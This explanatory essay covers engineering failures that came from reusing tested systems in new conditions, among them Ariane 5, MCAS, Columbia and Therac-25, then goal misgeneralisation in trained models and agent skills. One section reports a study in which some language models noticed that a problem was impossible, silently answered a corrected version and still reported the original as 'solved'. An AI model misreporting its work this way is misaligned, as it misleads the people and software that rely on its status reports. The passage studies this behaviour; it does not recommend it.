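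Waiting for such a test has drawbacks too, but for Challenger they were fairly small. NASA had already postponed the launch by a day because of high winds, and two days before that, forecasters had predicted temperatures in the mid-sixties.

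## Tested machines and software reused in new conditions

A procedure can drift into new conditions gradually, but engineers can also move a whole machine or program into them in one step. Suppose the company turns its restart instruction into a script that restarts a hung web server, waits 40 seconds, and restarts it again if it hasn't come back. After 3,000 runs without trouble, an engineer copies the script to only the databases whose storage format can recover from an interrupted write. One of them hangs and, after the restart, needs ten minutes to replay its log of changes. The script restarts it every 40 seconds, so the replay may never finish.

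The engineer had fair reasons to trust the script. It had a long record, nobody had changed it, and a copy of a program contains the same instructions as the original. But every machine in that record could come back within 40 seconds, and that limit was written into the code, where nobody had to read it. People who reuse a component usually know its reputation, but the details of its tests stay with the original team, if anyone wrote them down.

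A long record of use can also be weaker evidence of reliability for software than for a mechanical part. A worn bearing may fail on any day, so years of service help show how often bearings fail. A program with a design fault may run perfectly until it receives an input or enters a state that it can't handle.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software carried over from the Ariane 4.

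The software ran in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Before launch, while the rocket stands still, an alignment program works out which way is down and which way is north. After lift-off the program is useless because it treats the rocket's movement as sensor error. But on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that the launch team could stop the countdown in its last seconds and resume without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

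The alignment program calculated a value called the *horizontal bias*, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be extremely large, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, ten seconds before the program would have stopped by itself, the value passed the limit, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. If the value grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, an Ariane 4 would have reached only about a fifth of the limit by then.

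The engineers knew that conversions like this could fail. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias did have a safe margin. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against a trajectory, and the source code did not explain why they were unprotected. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The flight planners knew how fast the rocket would go, and the programmers could have worked out the speed at which the conversion would fail, but the specification did not compare the two speeds.

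Ariane 5 carried a backup unit with the same hardware and software. The backup underwent the same motion, so it failed for the same reason, about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense for a random hardware fault because a backup is unlikely to fail at the same time. If each of two units has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, both will fail on about one flight in a million. But if both contain the same software fault and receive the same input, the chance that both fail is the same as the chance that one does. The rocket's designers had planned only for random faults. Restarting the unit in flight was not feasible either, because recalculating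 the rocket's attitude was too difficult. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

A test on the ground would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have simulated the flight by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it accelerometer signals for the planned trajectory, but nobody did. The project originally planned to include the real units in its simulations of whole flights, but decided in 1992 to use a software model instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The inquiry accepted the technical arguments for this, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals, but saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the unit alone, or its use on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced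 the failure.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft might not otherwise have met the handling rules in tight turns at high speed. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a tanker version of the Boeing 767 already had a function of the same name. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that reviewed the aircraft's certification, had no concerns about the high-speed function when everything was working (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

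During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to correct this. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. Gates and Baker (2019), in the Seattle Times article *The inside story of MCAS*, reported that the limit on a single movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The original design acted only when both the *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the G-force were high. An aircraft can stall at low speed without a high G-force, so Boeing dropped that requirement. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could then set MCAS off in ordinary flight, because the MAX's version, unlike the tanker's, did not compare two sensors.

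The 737 MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous 737. American rules for modified aircraft require the manufacturer to reassess whatever it changes and whatever the changes affect, and the sensors counted as neither. On the older model, a false reading could produce false warnings, which crews had to sort out, but on the MAX it could also make the aircraft dive. Years of service on the older model provided no evidence about how crews would cope with false warnings and a dive at the same time.

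Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C, because Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case. Boeing had also analysed combinations of failures, but for these sensors it considered only the worst one, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Because that combination was already catastrophic, Boeing did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed the danger from a single false reading, which is more likely.

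The assessment also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react in four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. With the higher limit, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for just over nine seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

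The four-second figure came from guidance on how long test pilots, who know that a fault is coming, should wait before correcting it. The review team found no studies to support using it for airline crews. Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. In its review of the MAX's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement as separate safety issues.

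Boeing knew about the larger movement and the slow test pilot. At a meeting in 2013, some employees also worried that calling MCAS new could lead to more certification work and pilot training, and they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing later told the House Transportation Committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA and had called it new. Both accounts can be true, because information can reach a regulator without reaching the people who need it. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness FAA* (2021), the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change.

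Boeing could have exposed the problem by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and, without warning them, introducing one false angle-of-attack reading and letting all the resulting alarms sound. This would also have tested the design itself, which was poor at any speed because a reading from one sensor could cause the system to push the nose down repeatedly. The case is therefore only partly about a sound function used in the wrong conditions.

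### The Crater model and Columbia

Engineers sometimes knowingly use a tool outside its tested range because they have nothing better. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

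The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that engineers normally used Crater for small debris such as ice. Crater's calibration tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted the result for two reasons. Crater did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and in the calibration tests it had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred. The denser layer would still help against a larger piece, though it might not help enough. But the overestimates came only from tests with small pieces, so the engineers could not rely on Crater to overestimate the damage at 640 times the tested volume.

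The engineers' presentation to managers did include the missing condition. One slide gave both volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, but near the bottom. The heading above them was about how conservative the test data were, and would have reassured a manager who read only that.

The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon. Crater's alarming prediction was about tile, so it was not a correct warning that people ignored. For the leading edge, the engineers used results from ice impacts, which suggested that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees. Because foam is lighter than ice, they judged that it would not break through at angles up to 21 degrees. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

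That July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that the foam punched a hole 40 centimetres across. An earlier shot, in which only a corner of the block hit the panel, had merely cracked it. If the engineers had tried only one angle, they could have underestimated the danger even with a full-size test.

Such tests would have been hard to arrange during a 16-day flight, but NASA had known for two decades that foam could hit the shuttle. The engineers could also have looked for the damage. According to Spaceflight Now, photo analysts asked for images of Columbia in orbit because they had never seen such a large piece of foam hit so late in the ascent, but NASA's managers did not obtain them. The Board also found that NASA had certified the shuttle's bolt catchers by extrapolating from tests on similar ones,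 without testing the hardware that flew.

### Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

Sometimes a component works only because another part catches its errors. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or aim a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. If it fired the strong beam without the target in place, the patient received a huge dose.

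The earlier Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that stopped the beam when the settings were unsafe. For the Therac-25, AECL left out these safeguards and relied more on software, some of it from its earlier machines. At a hospital in Texas in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, and the machine fired the strong beam meant for X-rays while set up for electrons. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in his Therac-20. Students there had been triggering it by typing unusual sequences, which only blew fuses.

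The software's good record had depended on the hardware interlocks. AECL knew it had removed them, and hospitals knew about the blown fuses, but nobody connected the two. Counting how often the interlocks had stopped the beam on the old machines, and finding out why, would have revealed the fault before AECL removed them. Typing quick corrections on the new machine while measuring its beam would also have revealed it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. The last overdose came from a different software fault, but hardware that checked the beam independently could have guarded against both faults.

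### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot air defence system's performance depended on how long it had been switched on. The US Army designed it to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place. During the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia ran for more than 100 hours without a restart. On 25 February 1991, it failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

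The Patriot system counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer can't store 0.1 exactly in binary, and the Patriot cut it off after 24 bits, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. The General Accounting Office (1992) calculated in *Patriot Missile Defense* that this shifted the area where the radar looked for the missile by 687 metres. After eight hours the shift would have been 55 metres.

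The Army had a warning two weeks earlier, when data from Israel showed that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of running. It told users that very long running times could cause trouble, but did not say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Leaving a battery switched on for several days and then giving it a fast simulated target would have exposed the fault.

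### The case for leaving proven software alone

One repair to the Patriot's software made things worse. Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the program tracked a missile by subtracting one time from another. As long as both times contained the same error, most of it cancelled out. When programmers adapted the system for fast missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The program could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the error in the result.

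Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, found that between about 15% and 24% of the fixes they sampled from large operating systems were incorrect. Mohagheghi and colleagues (2004) compared new and reused components in a telecommunications system at Ericsson and found that the reused ones had fewer defects for their size. The components served related products from one company, so this result supports reuse only in similar conditions. The reused components may also have had fewer defects because engineers built them more carefully.

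Giving the backup separately written software might not have saved Ariane 5. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Different programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two teams working for Ariane could both have assumed that the horizontal bias would stay small, especially if neither had the new trajectory.

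The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought the project had probably kept the alignment program because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise. That was a reasonable argument against rewriting the program, but the engineers could still have tested it unchanged with Ariane 5's trajectory. If it had failed that test, they could have set it to switch off after lift-off, as the inquiry later recommended. Even that small change would have needed its own test, to make sure nothing else in the unit depended on the program.

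The company could treat its restart script the same way. A trial on a spare database with a long log to replay would reveal the endless restarts. Raising the wait to ten minutes for every machine would fix the databases, but a web server that needed a second restart would then stay down for ten minutes instead of 40 seconds. A separate wait for databases would leave the web servers' wait unchanged.

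## Trained models that apply a learned method where it does not hold

When the restart script kept interrupting the databases, an engineer could find the cause by reading the code, which contained the 40-second limit. Suppose the company replaces the script with a trained model, a program that learns its rule from examples. Nobody writes that rule down, so the staff can judge it only by the model's output on the cases they test.

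Suppose the company collects 1,000 past hangs, each recorded with the machine's readings and whether a restart was the right response. Restarting was right in 995 of them, and in the other five the machine was a database in the middle of a write. A model that restarts everything is right 99.5% of the time, so training rewards it nearly as well as a model that takes disk activity into account. Without those five cases, training could not distinguish the two rules. But on a group of databases that are all writing to disk, the two rules give opposite answers every time.

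The readings include disk activity, which is enough to identify the dangerous cases. The model may still learn to ignore it, because doing so barely worsened its performance in training.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

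Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal. The rules "move right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward in training, and the researchers expect training to favour whichever rule is easier to learn.

The agent might have learned to go to the end wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different wrong rules, and the training scores did not reveal either one.

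The test score can also overstate what an agent has learned. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was placed at random. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

More varied training largely fixes this case. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. It took more variation to fix the problem in a maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers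 let the cheese appear in a wider area around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their method produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the method, and the algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

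### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how often the right and wrong rules must call for different actions in training for it to protect against the wrong rule. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two rules call for different actions in a share α of training cases. An agent that always follows the wrong rule loses nothing in the other cases, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops short of the best possible score by some small amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that follows the wrong rule.

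For the company's restart model, α is 0.5%. If its developers accept any model within 1% of a perfect score, they may accept one that restarts everything.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training cases by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in that case. While the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains on more of those mazes. They proved that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this objective is also within ε of the best score on any other mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based training methods were better than ordinary training at preventing the wrong rule, but agents still sometimes learned it.

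The proof assumes that developers can generate the cases that reveal where the method fails, and can score them correctly. A simulator that contained only web servers could not produce a database in the middle of a write, no matter how the developers chose cases from it.

### A sepsis predictor in other hospitals

A hospital that buys a trained model has to rely largely on the seller's tests, because it can't produce more cases to test the model on when it needs them. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, also offers a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. The first version used logistic regression, with inputs such as laboratory results and medication. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented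 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

A common measure for such a model is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that earlier research on admitted patients found that, at the standard alert settings, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would catch about 23 cases, miss about 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

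The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects more than the change of hospitals. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The two tests therefore counted different cases as sepsis. The researchers also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model uses medication data, so a high score might partly reflect treatment that a doctor had already started. In old records, many of the patients who will develop sepsis are also already under treatment for suspected sepsis, much as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun, but an alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor acts.

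*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, gives more direct evidence that the hospital matters. It reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Those figures look much better than 0.63, but the studies also differ in ways other than the version tested. Performance still varied widely between institutions, most alerts were false, and the study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

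The measured AUC also depends heavily on whether researchers evaluate the model by hospital stay or by individual prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay. By individual prediction, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward sees, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. TechTarget describes a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025, in which the sepsis model averaged 0.65.

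### Maths problems that no longer fit the method

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference caused an error. With written problems, researchers can change one condition and keep the rest. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of American competition problems, each in two ways, changing as little of the text as possible. One rewrite, the control, changed details such as the numbers but could still be solved by the original method. The other could not be solved that way and needed a harder method. Both had new answers, so a model could not succeed by repeating the original answer.

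All 18 language models did worse when the method no longer worked. The table gives the percentage of problems that four of them solved.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The control shows that new wording and numbers barely hurt the strongest models. The remaining drop may not all come from misapplied methods, because the third set was also harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read wrong answers from models that had solved an easier version of the same problem. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reusing what the model had learned without checking that it still applied. These estimates rest on 20 errors. If that means 20 per model, the 95% range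 for o1-mini is about 19% to 64%, so the two models may not differ.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, are to give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered problem, the presenters have an order, and the first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of those, it stated the new conditions correctly, then simplified them to "all three sit consecutively" and answered 1/12.

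A worked example can make this worse. Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem with its solution before asking the altered one. The example corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' earlier errors, but it also caused them to fail many problems they had solved without it. For most models the net gain was under five percentage points. An automatic search by similarity of meaning would usually have retrieved that misleading example, because it nearly always ranked the original problem first, whether or not the original method still worked.

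These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can solve. The comparison with the control set is still useful, because a low score on difficult problems does not by itself show whether a model chose the wrong method.

Models can also fail to use a method that still applies. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, disguised ten standard planning puzzles and a Sudoku. All three language models they tested correctly formulated a problem about building cars with optional features, but got it wrong when it was changed into one about knapsacks with accessories. When the problems had both a new setting and a misleading sentence, often one containing the word "maximise", the best model recognised 5 of the 11. Some of those sentences could fairly be read as asking for a maximum, so some of these failures were not the model's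 fault.

### Thirty impossible engineering problems

The altered maths problems still had answers, but changing a condition in an engineering problem can leave it with none. A calculation that ignores this may describe a structure that can't exist. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on such problems between 28 September and 1 October 2026.

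Researchers wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems to test a model. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other was made impossible by changing one value or assumption. One pair concerns a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but never pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. In the valid version a gauge shows that lift, but in the impossible one it shows the end 2.84 mm *below* its starting position. The model had to end its reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions gave no warning that a problem might be faulty.

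The valid version shows whether a model can do the mechanics and whether it simply rejects everything. One open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Anyone looking only at the impossible problems might have counted those 10 rejections as successful checks.

Answer keys in technical tests are often wrong, so Yang and Wang solved every problem by two independent methods and required the answers to agree to one part in a million. For three of the five types of problem, they also confirmed every planted flaw with separate engineering software.

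OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at solving valid problems correlated only loosely with rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven of the impossible problems and GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

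Three recent Claude models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) together failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 of them then answered a corrected version of the problem, for example by setting the gauge reading aside, and still reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the status would register a solved problem with numerical results. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared nowhere in the structured part of the answer that such software reads.

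### Three ways to miss a changed condition

Yang and Wang sorted the replies that failed to reject a flaw into three kinds, and all three occurred with the impossible beam. Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the gauge reading, and nothing in its reply suggested that it had checked the reading. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the gauge with the beam's behaviour but wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", although the mechanics showed that the end must lift. Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge contradicted the rest of the problem, then answered without using the reading and reported success.

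The model can therefore fail to notice the changed condition, misjudge it, or notice it but leave it out of its final report. The company's engineer could fail in the same ways. He might never look at the disk light, or he might see it flicker and decide that the machine is only writing to its log. Or he might note in a chat message that the database seems to be in the middle of a write, then restart it anyway and close the ticket as "fixed".

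The three engineers also need different remedies. One who never looks needs a prompt to look, while one who misreads the light needs to know more about databases. A better form for closing tickets would help neither, but it might be all the third engineer needs, provided somebody reads it before he acts.

The models tended to fail in different ways. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible state. That is worse than repairing the problem and solving it, because an engineer can at least use the answer to a corrected problem.

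The first kind is the hardest to establish, because a model may detect a flaw without mentioning it in its reply. Roth and colleagues had the same difficulty with reactor crews who may have reasoned silently. The labels also came from AI models rather than human experts. Two models labelled the replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. The two raters agreed well, but Yang and Wang revised the categories after seeing where the raters disagreed, and all three models were among the 14 under test. The finding that models answered a corrected problem is firmer, because separate numerical checks supported it.

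In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each, and had people code the responses. Some problems made no sense, such as an old question that gives the number of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. The model o3 solved every ordinary problem every time, but it answered 29% of the senseless ones as if nothing were wrong. In another 16% of cases, it remarked on the oddity but still did the calculation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, remarked on the oddity and then calculated anyway in only 3% of cases.

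For some of these problems, answering anyway may be a reasonable guess at what the user wants. The models were told that they were solving a mathematical word problem, and a pupil who gets a strange question in class also tends to assume that the teacher wants a number. An engineer with a faulty gauge might be glad of an answer that leaves out its reading. The models' mistake in the mechanics problems was to present such an answer as a solution to the original problem.

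### What happened when models could report a flaw

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with a different answer form. It replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but did not tell the models to look for defects. For comparison, they reran the original form over the same period.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, old form → new | Valid problems solved, old form → new |
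|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Rejection rose in all four models, and the increase was statistically significant in all but Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. Asking about defects probably made Opus 4.8 check for them, as well as making them easier to report. It now rejected all 30, although most of its earlier misses had not mentioned a flaw. A form that only made reporting easier should have helped mainly the models that had already noticed the flaws.

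Three models solved fewer valid problems with the new form, so whether it is worth using for them depends on how common impossible problems are. With the new form, Opus 4.8 rejected 21 more impossible problems and solved five fewer valid ones. If accepting an impossible problem does as much harm as failing a valid one, the new form is better for Opus 4.8 once more than about 19% of problems are impossible. For Sonnet 5.5, which rejected three more and solved four fewer, the threshold is 57%. If accepting an impossible problem does ten times as much harm, the thresholds drop to about 2% and 12%. These estimates are rough because there were so few problems, and the loss of four or five solutions could partly be chance.

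Models have shown similar weaknesses on medical questions. Yang and Wang cite two 2025 studies. In one, by Griot and colleagues, models failed on altered and unanswerable questions. In the other, by Chen and colleagues, models complied with illogical requests that they had the knowledge to recognize as wrong. Some of those models rejected more of the requests when explicitly told they could refuse. Yang and Wang's form may have worked partly by giving similar permission, but they did not design their retest to test this.

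Their results also come from a narrow set of problems. All 30 pairs belong to five types, which the researchers chose partly because Sonnet 5 struggled with them. Eight of the 12 misses by the three recent models involved the beam and its gauge. The models worked from text alone, without the software an engineer would use to check a calculation.

The results also varied over time. In its first three runs, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems. In the retest, which began about a day later, it rejected 12 with the same instructions and the same model name. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind that name had changed or whether its results vary more than the first three runs showed. A company that tested Opus 5 in the first round and deployed it the next day would have had no warning of the difference.

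## AI agents that reuse stored instructions

People can give a model written instructions, which anyone can check, unlike the rule a model learns in training. A *skill* is a stored package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent can load for a type of task. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 47,150 different skills from public collections and companies. A skill saves an agent from working out the same steps every time, but if the skill leaves out a scope condition, every agent that loads it works without that condition.

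### From a stored file to an agent's actions

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, describe a skill as a package, usually a folder built around a file called SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a short description of when to use the skill, followed by the steps and often by rules and a list of checks to run at the end. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and worked examples, which the agent opens only if it needs them.

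When a user sets a task, the agent compares it with the descriptions of the available skills and loads the main text of any that seem to fit. The model then reads that text along with the user's request. The text can influence which files the agent opens, which commands it runs, how it tests its work and when it stops, but the model can also disregard it. Li and colleagues found that agents in OpenAI's Codex CLI often acknowledged a skill and then worked out their own solution.

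Suppose the company has an AI agent on call at night and asks it to write a skill from the records of five successful restarts, all of them on web servers. The agent produces this:

```
name: restart-hung-server
description: Use when a server has stopped responding.

1. Confirm that SERVER does not answer a request.
2. Run scripts/restart.sh SERVER.
3. Wait 40 seconds and send another request.
4. If SERVER answers, report the problem as solved.
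```

The description determines when the skill applies, and the order database fits it. The skill contains nothing about stored data. The machine names in the records, such as web-04, were a clue, but the agent replaced them with a placeholder so that the skill would work on other machines. The last two steps would also not reveal any damage, since a database that has lost orders still answers requests.

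Skill writers remove such details on purpose. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills from records of earlier runs. They told it to make each skill general enough for similar tasks and to replace task-specific file paths and data with placeholders. Their template also had a heading for preconditions, where a warning about stored data belongs. But the records of five web server restarts, like the staff's own log, give a model little reason to include that warning.

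### An average gain and sixteen falls

Li and colleagues tested skills on 84 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, manufacturing and software engineering. Each agent worked in a *container*, a disposable, isolated computing environment, and a script checked the result. Across seven combinations of agent software and model, the average pass rate was 24.3% without skills and 40.6% with skills that reviewers had checked. The gain was 51.9 percentage points for healthcare tasks and 4.5 for software engineering, which the models had probably already learned well in training.

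On 16 of the 84 tasks, the pass rate was lower with the skills than without them. The largest fall was 39.3 percentage points, on a task about merging category trees, and the next was 14.3, on a power-flow calculation for an electricity grid. Some of the smaller falls could be chance, because each task had at most 35 runs with skills and 35 without. If agents pass a task half the time with or without skills, the pass rate with skills will still be at least 14 points lower in about one comparison in seven. A fall of 39 points would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in a thousand, so the skills for that task probably lowered the pass rate.

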